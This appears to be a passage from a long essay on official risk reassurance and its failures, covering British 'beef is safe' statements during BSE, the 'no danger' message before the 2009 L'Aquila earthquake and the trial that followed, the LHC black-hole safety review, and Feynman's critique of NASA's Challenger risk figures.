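It was only several years later, Acheson wrote, that he learned that "for some people" the word "safe" without qualification "means zero risk". His successor, Kenneth Calman, knew of that meaning and rejected it. The BSE Inquiry's *Public Pronouncements by the CMO on the human health implications of BSE* (1999), a working paper that sets out the evidence without judging it, records what he said. When we call someone a safe driver, Calman explained, we don't mean that the person will never have an accident. He cited a standards document that defined "safe" as free from unacceptable risk or harm. He also thought that many people had understood him, since some of them stopped eating beef. (It seems more likely that those people had not believed him.)

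The inquiry put this definition to representatives of consumer organisations. Mrs Kimbell called it "rubbish, absolute rubbish". Mr Simpson pointed out that people know driving is risky, whereas the risk from BSE was unknown. Mr Crampton said that passengers can reduce their risk by choosing a sober driver or travelling in daylight, but shoppers had no known way to make beef safer. His organisation had taken "beef is safe" to mean that beef was as safe as lamb, pork or any other food that nobody suspected of being unsafe. Mr Prentice thought that Calman's explanation would have made an interesting footnote to the original statements, but nobody had been given it.

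Calman was right about how people ordinarily use the word "safe". They call ladders and aeroplanes safe even though they know that people sometimes die using them. But an insurer can count a driver's crashes, and nobody had a comparable record for beef. The word "unacceptable" also doesn't specify who decides which risks are acceptable. Shoppers could not decide whether to accept a small chance of a fatal brain disease if they didn't know that the government was asking them to take it.

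The Independent reported that Calman, in one of his annual reports, defined a "negligible" risk as one below one in a million and said that "safe" should mean negligible, not zero. This was an improvement, but it came too late for anyone who had listened to Acheson in 1990. It also did not help with BSE, because nobody had the measurements to show whether the risk from beef was above or below one in a million.

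Phillips suggested to Calman that "beef is safe" could mean either that the disease cannot pass from cattle to people, or that it might pass but the government was removing the dangerous parts. He wondered whether the public had heard only "you cannot catch BSE from beef, period". Calman replied that he had meant the second meaning, and that this was "implicit if not explicit" in the precautions the government had taken.

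A father who believes that people cannot catch BSE has nothing to ask before he buys mince for his children. If he knows that their safety depends on slaughterhouse workers removing every spinal cord, he can ask whether anyone is checking, and so can his newspaper and his member of parliament. The claim that workers were removing every cord was the easiest claim about beef to test, and calling beef "safe" hid that claim. Acheson wrote that his advice would have been "unassailable" if workers had removed all the banned offal and farmers had given up all their sick cattle.

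The Meat and Livestock Commission, which promoted British meat, went on advertising beef as safe. Farmers Weekly's *MLC defends its safe beef claim during crisis* reports that the commission's former head, Colin Maclean, defended the claim as "still correct in principle" even if the ban was not absolute. By that standard, the advertisements would have been correct however many slaughterhouses were careless. The inquiry disagreed, and criticised Maclean for a 1995 campaign in which hyperbole displaced accuracy, according to Driver (2000), in *BSE*. Calman had endorsed some of the commission's advertisements as late as December 1995, although he told the inquiry that he seriously doubted at the time that the controls were working. Farmers Weekly's *Safe beef `did not mean zero risk* (1998) reports that he was shocked to learn of the breaches, and had clashed with ministry officials over how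 to describe them.

### The evidence changes and the sentence does not

In August 1990 researchers infected a pig with BSE by injection. Hilary Pickles, the doctor who led the Department of Health's work on BSE, later said that her opinion against eating cattle offal had probably hardened at that point. In February 1992 officials learned that a marmoset, a small monkey, had developed the disease in a laboratory. Tyrrell's committee considered each result and decided that people needed no further protection. This was defensible because a laboratory injection is a much harsher test than exposure through food.

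The next alarm came when a dairy farmer who had had a cow with BSE died of CJD. The surveillance unit published his case in *The Lancet* in March 1993 with a rough calculation. About 120,000 people worked in dairy farming in England and Wales, and over a third of farms had had BSE. About one person in two million gets CJD each year. At that rate, the unit could expect 0.05 cases among farmers with affected herds in its two and a half years of work, so the chance of seeing even one was about 5 percent.

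The unit had compared many occupations, so some suspicious-looking coincidences were bound to turn up. It had also found CJD cases in a vicar and an art teacher, which were statistically even less likely, and nobody suspected that working as a vicar caused CJD. The unit called a link with BSE "at most conjectural". The farmer was later confirmed to have had the ordinary form of CJD, which supported the unit's caution.

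The BSE Inquiry records that Calman responded by announcing that there was no scientific evidence of a causal link and that Acheson's advice of 16 May 1990 "remains valid". He was right about the farmer, but he was renewing a sentence that officials had written in a hurry before the expert committee met to discuss the cat. According to Hansard (1994), a junior agriculture minister, Nicholas Soames, repeated that sentence in May 1994 in answer to a question about BSE in food.

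A month later, tests on mice showed that the intestines of infected calves could carry the disease. The committee called the risk to people "minuscule if it occurs at all", but warned that it could not yet give a definitive answer. Calman and the chief vet published this advice in full and proposed adding the intestines and thymus of calves to the ban. A patient reader could have learned a good deal about the uncertainty from their statement, but it ended with a line better suited to a headline, Calman's declaration that there was "not the slightest evidence that eating beef or hamburgers causes CJD".

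Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that the reassurance made beef more dangerous. Once ministers had said that people were fully protected, any new precaution would suggest that they hadn't been. In September 1989, while planning the offal ban, officials discussed mechanically recovered meat, the scraps that machines strip from bones, which often included nervous tissue. They saw that restricting it would draw attention to other risky parts outside the ban, and according to the minutes, "It was agreed not to raise it". In February 1990 environmental health officers proposed a change that would have cost very little. Slaughterhouse workers would take the meat off a cow's head before splitting the skull, so that brain would not contaminate it. Ministers had qualms about the existing practice, but civil servants persuaded them to leave it alone because new rules would "fuel debate on BSE generally"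 and lead to demands about spinal cords.

### March 1996

During 1995 doctors began to find an unusual form of CJD in exceptionally young people. The committee Tyrrell had once chaired concluded that exposure to BSE was the most probable cause, and the government announced this conclusion on 20 March 1996. The same day, Calman recorded a telephone message telling callers that he would continue to eat beef. Doctors named the disease variant CJD (vCJD). It had killed 86 people by February 2001, according to Hansard (2001). The British total had reached 178 by the early 2020s, with the last death in 2016.

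Spread over some 58 million people, 178 deaths come to about three in a million for the whole epidemic, and far less than one in a million per year. If Calman's scale is read as a yearly rate, the average person's risk was negligible and beef was safe. A speaker who had used that definition all along could insist that he had never been wrong. The parents of a dead 19-year-old would hardly agree, and neither did the public, which had not known that "safe" allowed for any deaths.

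The low total doesn't vindicate the officials' confidence either, because they could not have known it would be low. As late as 1999, one published estimate of future cases ranged from about 100 to a million. Warnings near the upper end of that range turned out to be thousands of times too high, but in 1990 nobody had the measurements to rule out a catastrophe of that size.

### Did the government lie?

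Phillips and his colleagues published their report in October 2000, after hearing from more than 600 witnesses. They concluded that the government had not lied about BSE. Ministers and officials had sincerely believed the risk was remote, and they wanted to prevent an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry found that this campaign of reassurance was a mistake, and that the public felt betrayed in March 1996. It described the aim of the official approach as "sedation". It criticised the chief medical officers for England and Scotland for saying beef was safe without adding that this depended on the controls working.

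Van Zwanenberg and Millstone are much harsher, arguing that policymakers "repeatedly claimed a certainty which was unavailable and which they knew to be unavailable". They also reject the inquiry's finding that the ministry did not favour farmers over consumers. In 1988, for example, the agriculture minister John MacGregor refused to compensate farmers for destroying sick cattle. His private secretary recorded that MacGregor wanted to know where the offsetting savings would come from and thought the proposal would make the position on exports "much worse, not better".

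The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different statements. Ministers were not lying when they said "The risk to people is remote", a claim about beef that they believed and had heard from their advisers. "There is clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe" was a claim about the evidence, and the government's own committee had just advised that the science did not support a categorical denial of risk. It is hard to prove that Gummer had that advice in mind when he spoke to the Commons, and he may have used "perfectly safe" as loosely as Calman used "safe". But his department had been told, so van Zwanenberg and Millstone have the stronger argument on this point, although the department's knowledge does not establish that any particular minister set out to deceive.

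In its first volume (paragraphs 1291 to 1301), the inquiry explains why it thinks openness would have worked better. Official advice protects people only if they believe it, and they believe it when they trust the officials giving it. Officials earn that trust by being open, including about what they don't know. Scares thrive when people suspect that the government is hiding something. If officials discuss their doubts in public, people are more likely to accept a reassurance when one is justified. The inquiry therefore wanted advisory committees to publish their advice and their reasoning. By then the government had created a Food Standards Agency, whose board meets in public.

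This reasoning depends on people responding sensibly to uncertainty, and Acheson had a serious reason to doubt that they would. A scientist's false allegations about the whooping cough vaccine had put many parents off it. Between 1980 and 1988, 123 people in England died of measles and 50 of whooping cough, and Acheson attributed these deaths to incomplete vaccination. In June 1989 he asked ministers to delay an announcement about BSE. Manufacturers used material from cattle in some vaccines, and he warned that the announcement might set off another vaccine scare. Ministers went ahead anyway, and no scare followed.

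## Why were the people of L'Aquila told there was no danger?

On 31 March 2009 a senior Italian official told local television that there was "no danger" from the tremors that had been shaking the city of L'Aquila for months. At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people in the city and nearby towns. The reassurance had failed within a week, much faster than the one about beef, which British ministers repeated for six years before it failed. Courts then spent more than four years working out who had said what, so we can follow the reassurance almost hour by hour.

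L'Aquila is the capital of Abruzzo, a mountainous region of central Italy, and earthquakes largely destroyed it in 1461 and 1703. The tremors began in October 2008. *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011), a report for the journal *Nature*, gives the prosecutors' count of 69 tremors in January 2009, 78 in February and 100 in March. Seismologists call such a cluster a swarm, and most swarms end without a large earthquake.

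### The man with the radon detectors

Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, had built four detectors for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. He believed that radon levels fluctuate in the 24 hours before an earthquake. He posted his readings online and shared his predictions with journalists and a network of acquaintances. He had never published a peer-reviewed paper on the method. An international commission that reviewed the case called his findings "unsatisfactory" and noted that he had made two false forecasts.

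His warnings alarmed people who were already frightened. L'Unità (2010), an Italian newspaper, printed part of a telephone call that investigators had recorded on 12 March. An aide told Guido Bertolaso, head of Italy's Department of Civil Protection, that "that fool" was predicting a devastating earthquake that night and that L'Aquila was in a terrible state of anxiety. Bertolaso replied that he would report the man for spreading false alarm. Giuliani says that civil protection officials reported him on 30 March and forbade him to make public statements.

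Bertolaso had some reason to fear false alarms. In 1985 Giuseppe Zamberletti, then the head of civil protection, evacuated several villages in Tuscany because of a swarm. No large earthquake came, and Zamberletti was investigated for causing a panic.

### A meeting to calm people

On the morning of 30 March 2009 the regional civil protection office announced in a press release that it foresaw no more shocks. That afternoon a tremor of magnitude 4.1 hit the city, the strongest of the swarm so far. The mayor, Massimo Cialente, closed a primary school so that inspectors could check it for damage.

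Bertolaso was furious about the press release and telephoned Daniela Stati, the regional councillor responsible for civil protection. Imperiale and Vanclay (2019), in *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*, quote the call from the trial documents. Bertolaso told Stati that her staff must never write that there would be no more earthquakes, "because this is bullshit". He said he was sending Italy's best seismologists to L'Aquila to "shut up any imbecile". They would say that a hundred tremors of magnitude 4 were better than silence, because tremors release energy, "and therefore there will never be the big one". He was calling the meeting "because we want to reassure and calm people", and described it as more of a media move.

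In one telephone call, Bertolaso scolded Stati's staff for promising that no earthquake would come and planned to have scientists promise much the same. But his department's press release told the public that the experts would give citizens all the information science had about the tremors. Blitz Quotidiano reports that the release also said the department had not raised any alarm.

### One hour on 31 March

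The experts came from the Major Risks Commission, a 21-member body that advises the Department of Civil Protection and usually meets in Rome. Its rules require at least ten members to attend, but only four came. Two other scientists joined them: Giulio Selvaggi, who ran the national earthquake centre, and Mauro Dolce, who ran the department's seismic risk office. Bertolaso sent his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, and Zamberletti, by then the Commission's president, was also absent. About a dozen local officials and other outsiders sat in, which surprised the scientists. The meeting lasted an hour.

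Someone asked whether the swarm could lead to an earthquake like the one of 1703. Enzo Boschi, the president of the National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology, answered that this was unlikely in the short term, "but the possibility cannot be totally excluded". Selvaggi later told prosecutors he had pointed out that swarms had preceded some recent strong earthquakes, although most swarms did not lead to one. Franco Barberi, the volcanologist who chaired the meeting, said that no instrument could predict earthquakes and that the swarm predicted nothing. He added that L'Aquila would have a big earthquake sooner or later, and that the only defence was to strengthen its buildings.

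Most of this was sound, but it did little to help people decide where to sleep. "Unlikely" can mean a chance of one in ten or one in a million. Boschi was also answering a question about an earthquake like the one in 1703, and a smaller one can still bring down a house. Barberi had compiled a survey in 1999 that put more than 550 masonry buildings in L'Aquila at medium to high risk of collapse in a major earthquake. Prosecutors say this hardly came up at the meeting. Boschi complained in a letter later that year that "actions to be undertaken were not even minimally discussed".

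Stati asked whether local politicians like her and Cialente should pay attention to people spreading alarm. Barberi replied that the Commission should not waste time on prediction. Stati ended by thanking the experts for statements that would "allow me to reassure the public".

According to a document of the Camera dei Deputati, the lower house of Italy's parliament, Boschi complained that De Bernardinis broke off the meeting at 7:30 p.m., before it had agreed on anything, because officials had already scheduled a press conference for that time. Nobody had drawn up minutes. The draft minutes date from 2 April and the final version from 6 April, after the earthquake, so residents could not read Boschi's caveat while it might still have helped them.

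### What people heard instead

After the meeting Barberi told a reporter that predicting earthquakes was impossible and that anyone who claimed to have an instrument for it was a cheat who frightened people. Mayor Cialente passed on engineers' reasoning that the tremors shook the ground quickly but moved it very little, so people felt them strongly while buildings suffered less. He concluded that there should be "absolutely" no risk to the structure of buildings. He meant tremors like those of the swarm, but people living in old apartment blocks could easily think he meant their own buildings and any earthquake.

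The interview people remembered was with De Bernardinis. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* explains that he recorded it a few hours before the meeting and the station broadcast it afterwards. Several accounts get this order wrong, including Scientific American's *Italian Seismologists on Trial* and an otherwise careful essay by Etienne and Palermo (2012), *The L'Aquila earthquake case is not "science on trial"*. Viewers had even less chance of getting it right, because they knew that the country's leading experts had just met and they saw an official telling them what scientists thought.

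The Procura della Repubblica di L'Aquila's *Memoria del P.M*, the prosecutors' written case, contains a full transcript of the interview. The interviewer asked whether the swarm had gone on unusually long. De Bernardinis answered that the scientists would now assess that, and that he was only an operations man. A little later he said that there was no danger, and that the scientific community kept confirming to him that the situation was favourable because of "a continuous discharge of energy". He also asked people to remain alert without being anxious. When the interviewer suggested a good glass of wine in the meantime, he agreed and recommended a Montepulciano.

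De Bernardinis cited the scientists' backing before they had met to discuss the question. The source of his idea about energy is still disputed. His lawyer said that De Bernardinis was a hydraulic engineer who had merely repeated what scientists told him. Selvaggi and another scientist at the meeting, Claudio Eva, told prosecutors that they strongly disagreed with the idea. Bertolaso had used it in a phone call the day before the meeting. The official minutes do not mention it, but evidence at the trial indicated that Barberi had asked about it during the meeting and that nobody had rejected it.

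### How much energy can small tremors release?

Nobody defined "no danger", so no measurement could directly contradict it, but simple arithmetic would have been enough to check the claim about energy.

Each additional unit of magnitude means 10^1.5, or about 32, times as much energy. An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 is 2.3 units above a tremor of magnitude 4, so it releases 10^(1.5 × 2.3), or roughly 2,800, times as much energy. Bertolaso's hundred tremors of magnitude 4 would therefore release less than 4 percent of the energy of the earthquake that came.

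L'Aquila had far fewer than a hundred of them. The prosecutors listed seven tremors of magnitude 3 or more between 30 March and the night of the earthquake, and only one reached 4. Together the seven released about a thousandth of the energy of the main earthquake, and the hundreds of weaker tremors add very little. The list uses a different magnitude scale from the one used for the main earthquake's usual figure of 6.3. Converting the largest tremor to that scale makes it a 4.4 and raises the seven tremors' share to roughly a quarter of one percent.

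This shows that the swarm could not have used up the energy of a large earthquake, but it doesn't show how likely one was. To estimate that likelihood, seismologists look at how earlier swarms ended. In a 1988 study of three other earthquake-prone areas of Italy, Giuseppe Grandori and his colleagues found that when a swarm included a medium-sized shock, a major earthquake followed within several days about 2 percent of the time. Grandori told Hall that the figure for L'Aquila was probably similar. Thomas Jordan, the American seismologist who chaired the international commission, said that such a shock raises the short-term risk 100-fold to nearly 1,000-fold, although the risk remains low.

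The two estimates are roughly consistent. An engineer who advised the prosecutors calculated that an earthquake as violent as the one in 2009 strikes L'Aquila about once in 325 years, which gives a chance of about 1 in 17,000 in an ordinary week. Multiplying that chance by 100 gives 0.6 percent, and by 1,000 gives 6 percent. This check is rough because the researchers used different methods and may define a major earthquake slightly differently.

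A 2 percent chance means that 98 out of 100 alarms would be false, so no mayor could evacuate a city every time the ground shook. But a family might still decide that a 1 in 50 chance of disaster justified spending one night in the car. That chance is 20,000 times the level that Kenneth Calman, Britain's chief medical officer, called negligible. De Bernardinis may have meant only that there was no more danger than usual. If so, he was wrong by a factor of at least 100, by Jordan's figures. Boschi's "unlikely" was correct, but would have been equally correct in an ordinary week, when the chance was hundreds of times smaller.

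### The night of 5 April

Many people in L'Aquila protected themselves by habitually going outside after a tremor. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, told Hall that whenever his father felt a tremor at night, he took the family to a small piazza. The children slept in the car with their mother while he stood outside with the other fathers until morning.

Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April a tremor of magnitude 3.9 shook the city, and another of 3.5 followed about two hours later. After the first one, Vittorini discussed with his wife, Claudia, and their terrified nine-year-old daughter, Fabrizia, whether to go outside. He remembered hearing that each shock made a big earthquake less likely, and he persuaded them to stay inside. When the big earthquake struck, their building, a reinforced concrete block from 1962, collapsed at once. Rescuers pulled him out six hours later, but his wife and daughter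 had died.

Maurizio Cora, a lawyer who lived nearby, told prosecutors a similar story. After the strong tremor of 30 March, he and his family went to the grounds of the city's castle. On 5 April they talked it over "rationally", recalled the official reassurances and stayed at home. His wife and two daughters died. According to Vittorini, the old people of L'Aquila went outside that night as they always had, while those who were used to television, the internet and science stayed inside.

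Most people who stayed inside survived. By early May officials had counted 305 dead, 135 of whom had died in 15 reinforced concrete buildings, about 1 percent of the city's stock. Residents therefore needed to know about both the tremors and their own buildings, but nobody at the press conference gave them advice on either that they could act on.

### What were the scientists accused of?

In June 2010 prosecutors announced manslaughter charges against De Bernardinis and the six scientists: Barberi, Boschi, Selvaggi, Dolce, Eva and the engineer Gian Michele Calvi. More than 5,000 members of the scientific community signed an open letter to Italy's president, protesting that the men faced trial for failing to predict an earthquake. The American Association for the Advancement of Science called the charges "unfair and naive". Many people still remember the case as a trial of scientists for failing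 to predict an earthquake that no one could have predicted.

The L'Aquila prosecutor's office accused the seven of assessing the risk superficially and giving the public "incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information". It stated in its written case that it did not blame them for failing to foresee the earthquake, raise an alarm or evacuate the city. "I know they can't predict earthquakes," the prosecutor Fabio Picuti told Hall. Vittorini, who became a leader of the victims' families, agreed that nobody could have predicted the earthquake. He said the families had wanted clearer information so that they could make their own choices.

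The scientific community's fear did have some basis, however. Cocco, Cultrera and colleagues argue in *The l'Aquila trial* that the first court misused seismological results by treating them as a tool that could have predicted an imminent large earthquake. A judge who expects experts to read a swarm as a warning comes close to expecting a prediction, especially if he already knows that a large earthquake followed. But telling people "there is no danger", unlike telling them "we cannot tell you whether an earthquake is coming", gives them a reason to drop their old precautions.

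### Can a sentence on television cause a death?

The prosecution had to show that the reassurance had caused deaths, and it tried to do so for only some of the 309 people who died. *When Science Meets Responsibility* (Simoncini, 2014) notes that the convictions concerned 29 of them. For each, the court needed evidence that the person had heard the reassurance, would otherwise have gone outside, and would have survived there.

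Relatives described how the victims' response to tremors that night differed from what they used to do. To explain the change, prosecutors called Antonello Ciccozzi, an anthropologist from L'Aquila. In *Il terremoto dell'Aquila e il processo alla Commissione Grandi Rischi* (2014), he argues that three causes had to combine for the victims to die: a destructive earthquake, houses that collapsed, and people who had accepted the "energy drain" story and so did not leave after two strong shocks. He drew on a theory from social psychology that people cope with an unfamiliar event by naming it and then giving the name a familiar meaning. In L'Aquila, the name was "swarm" and the meaning was a healthy release of pressure. People are especially ready to believe such an explanation when it comes from scientists.

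The judge, Marco Billi, accepted this argument. According to Simoncini, he relied on general rules of experience, including that an institution speaking with scientific authority is unusually persuasive. He rejected the defence's claim that journalists had distorted the experts' findings, because what the defendants had said in interviews matched the minutes.

The evidence is stronger for some families than for others. The Coras went out on 30 March, then heard the reassurance, and stayed in on 5 April. This is nearly as good a comparison as a court could get, although the family had also had six more days to get used to the tremors, and the tremor of 5 April was slightly weaker. The witnesses were also grieving and knew what had happened, which can change how people remember a decision. Ciccozzi, who had lived through the earthquake himself, selected testimony from people who said the reassurance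 had persuaded them. Such testimony can show that the reassurance persuaded some people, which was all he set out to show, but not how many.

In October 2012 Billi convicted all seven defendants and sentenced each to six years in prison. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. The appeal judges dismissed Ciccozzi's theory as untestable, but they kept the common-sense rule that people give special weight to official messages backed by science. They held De Bernardinis responsible for 13 of the deaths and cleared him of the other 16. Italy's highest court confirmed the outcome in November 2015, as Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports.

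### The case for the scientists

The scientists' defence was largely that they had told the truth to the people who asked them. Boschi had said for years that Abruzzo was the most dangerous earthquake zone in Italy. He told Hall that nobody could find a piece of paper on which he had written "be calm, don't worry", and that he learned of the press conference only after returning to Rome. Selvaggi told the appeal court that the experts had shown a hazard map with L'Aquila in purple, the colour for the highest hazard. Barberi's lawyer compared his client to someone who recommends flying because it is statistically the safest way to travel, and whose advice is still right if the plane crashes.

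The comparison fits Boschi's statement, which allowed for an unlikely earthquake, but not "no danger", which is more like telling a passenger that this plane will not crash.

The appeal judges accepted most of the defence. According to Imperiale and Vanclay's summary, they found that too few members had attended for it to be an official meeting of the Commission, and that nobody had proved the scientists knew of the plan to make a public statement. They also found that the scientists' analysis of the swarm was scientifically correct and that informing the public was the department's job. Billi had faulted the experts for ignoring the fragile houses, but the judges found that no regulation specified what a proper risk assessment had to contain. Italian civil protection law did not define disaster risk or prescribe a method for assessing it, so there was no written standard for the scientists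 to have breached.

This settles the criminal question fairly, at least for Boschi, Selvaggi, Eva and Calvi. Imperiale and Vanclay are less forgiving, and some evidence supports them. The trial established that Barberi and Dolce each telephoned Bertolaso on the evening of 31 March to report that the meeting had gone "as instructed". Boschi later said the scientists had not understood at the time that the meeting was meant to calm the population.

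For the next five days, newspapers, websites and television stations repeated De Bernardinis's claim that the scientific community considered the tremors favourable. Prosecutors found no sign that any of the scientists had publicly contradicted him. The law did not require them to, but they could have done so with one telephone call to a local newspaper.

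## When has scientific reassurance held up?

We cannot use British beef or L'Aquila to estimate how often official reassurance fails, because people remember both cases as failures. If Giuseppe Grandori's 2 percent figure for L'Aquila is roughly right, an official who announced "no danger" after every medium-sized shock in a swarm would be right about 98 times in 100. Prosecutors don't investigate the correct announcements, and researchers seldom write about them.

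An official who would give the same reassurance whatever the ground was doing deserves little credit when it turns out to be true. So we should ask whether anyone could have checked a reassurance at the time, as well as whether it turned out to be true.

### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

In 2008 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which smashes two beams of protons into each other. Critics feared that a collision might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. CERN asked five physicists to assess the risk. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) concluded that the collisions posed no danger.

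They argued that collisions like the LHC's had long been happening in nature. Cosmic rays, particles from space, constantly hit the atmosphere, and some of these collisions release more energy than any in the LHC. About 5 × 10^-14 cosmic rays of that energy strike each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Multiplying this by the Earth's surface (5 × 10^18 square centimetres) and its age (4.5 billion years) gives more than 3 × 10^22 collisions. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would see about 10^17 in its planned lifetime. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHCs, and the Sun, with 10,000 times the surface, about a billion. Any physicist could redo this calculation, and *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) gives a similar figure for the Earth, up to 600,000.

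By the rule of three, 100,000 LHCs' worth of natural collisions without a disaster would put the risk from one more LHC below 3 in 100,000. But this works only if the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones, and their products can move at very different speeds. When a cosmic ray hits the Earth, anything the collision creates keeps moving very fast and might pass straight through the planet. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so a black hole created there could be slow enough to stay inside the Earth.

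Ellis and colleagues had several answers. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate almost instantly, though nobody has observed this directly. If the black holes were stable and electrically charged, the Earth would have stopped even the fast ones, and billions of them would have collected inside it without doing any harm. If they were stable and uncharged, they could pass through the Earth but not through white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser. Black holes that could destroy the Earth quickly would have destroyed those stars long ago, but astronomers can still see such stars.

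The reviewers concluded that there was "no conceivable danger", and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee went further. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, the committee called the review "proof" that relied "only on solid experimental facts and firmly established theory". The underlying physics paper, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano (who was also one of the five reviewers), ultimately depended on observations of eight white dwarfs. The study also found that the reviewers claimed to follow on from a 2003 safety report but did not use its arguments to show that the LHC was safe. The new argument was stronger, but a reader might wonder whether CERN would have accepted any other conclusion.

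### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose that a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

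If one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and a flawed argument leaves a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe that a flawed argument missed is one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. Serious flaws are probably at least that common, since one statistical model suggested that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. Physicists also make mistakes when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. The test yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the ingredients, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

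The safety case for the RHIC, an earlier American collider, was also flawed. It relied partly on the Earth having survived so far. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this is weak evidence, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, even if most planets do not. They corrected the error and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. This supports the warning that experts can miss a flaw, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

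Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the LHC. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, so a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would allow a risk of at most 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and that CERN needed further analysis before going ahead.

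Ord and colleagues were right that nobody should take an extremely small calculated risk at face value. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke in Oxford of probabilities below 10^-40, which would require more confidence in a chain of human reasoning than anyone can justify. But we can also give ordinary error rates too much weight. The same legal paper uses them to suggest a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the LHC assessment was wrong, and says this chance accounts for most of the upper bound on the risk. Its 1 in 10 figure comes from a survey of statistical results in two leading journals, where most of the mistakes were in rounding or copying. Few mistakes of that kind would change a conclusion that the collider was safe. Ord and colleagues also gave the physicists credit for offering several arguments, since a flaw in one would not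 invalidate the others.

The LHC produced its first collisions in 2009 without destroying the Earth, but this is only weak evidence that the physicists' reassurance was sound. Even if the risk had been 1 in 1,000, the Earth would almost certainly have survived, and if it hadn't, nobody would have been left to observe the result. The better reason to believe the physicists is that they published each step of their argument, so their opponents could look for errors.

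### One in 100,000

Unlike the LHC reviewers, NASA's managers gave an overall probability of disaster for the Space Shuttle, and it was badly wrong. After the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, the physicist Richard Feynman joined the presidential commission that investigated. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He noted that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

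NASA's safety officer for launches counted nearly 2,900 flights of earlier rockets and found that 121, about 1 in 25, had failed. Feynman thought that a mature design built with special care might have a failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not below 1 in 1,000. NASA officials answered that those earlier rockets had carried no people, and wrote that the probability of success in a crewed programme "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

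The managers also reinterpreted their warnings. On earlier flights hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which were not designed to erode. On one flight it had eaten through a third of a seal's radius. An experiment had shown that a seal failed only when it was cut one full radius deep, so officials said they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. He argued that such a bridge would not have a safety factor of three, because the beam should not have cracked at all. When turbine blades in the main engines began to crack, some people at NASA proposed to count only a completely broken blade as a failure, and Feynman noted that no engine had yet failed by that definition.

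NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, *Challenger* and *Columbia*. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and about 40 percent if the engineers' had been.

The engineers may also have been too optimistic, at least about the early flights. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) cites a later reconstruction that put the risk of loss on the first flight at about 1 in 12. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights. If the risk was 1 in 12 on each flight, NASA had about a 12 percent chance of completing the 24 missions before *Challenger* without a loss, yet officials treated those missions as evidence of safety.

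Nobody could have calculated that risk exactly in 1986. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), in a comparison with AI, points out that *Challenger*'s engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. Rough expert estimates are often all that anyone has, but people can still make them carefully. According to Benjamin and colleagues, a detailed assessment just before the *Challenger* launch would have put the risk about five times too low. The first full study of nuclear reactors predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. The world had three such accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000, so the predicted rate was four times too low. The *Challenger* managers' estimate was off by a factor of 1,000 if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right.

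After the Challenger accident, the National Research Council told NASA to rely less on qualitative judgement and more on calculated probabilities, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. NASA's managers already had a numerical estimate of the risk, but little evidence for it. Its one advantage was that Feynman could compare it with the record and see that it was absurd, which he could not have done with a statement like "the Shuttle is safe".

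### "Substantially equivalent"

A company that wants to sell a new food additive can feed rats hundreds of times the dose a person would eat and look for damage. This doesn't work for a genetically modified (GM) soya bean, because a rat can eat only so many beans, and a diet of nothing else would make it ill. So in the 1990s regulators adopted the practice of comparing a GM food with its ordinary counterpart, which people had long eaten, and concentrating on the differences. They called this "substantial equivalence".

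In October 1999 Erik Millstone, who also studied the BSE affair, criticized the idea of "substantial equivalence" in *Nature* with Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer. They objected that nobody had defined how different a GM food could be before it stopped being equivalent. If a modified bean had the usual protein and fat but 15 percent less of some minor nutrient, one regulator could call it equivalent and another could refuse without either breaking a rule. The three critics also argued that similar chemistry did not show that a food was safe to eat, and they wanted regulators to require biological and toxicological tests.

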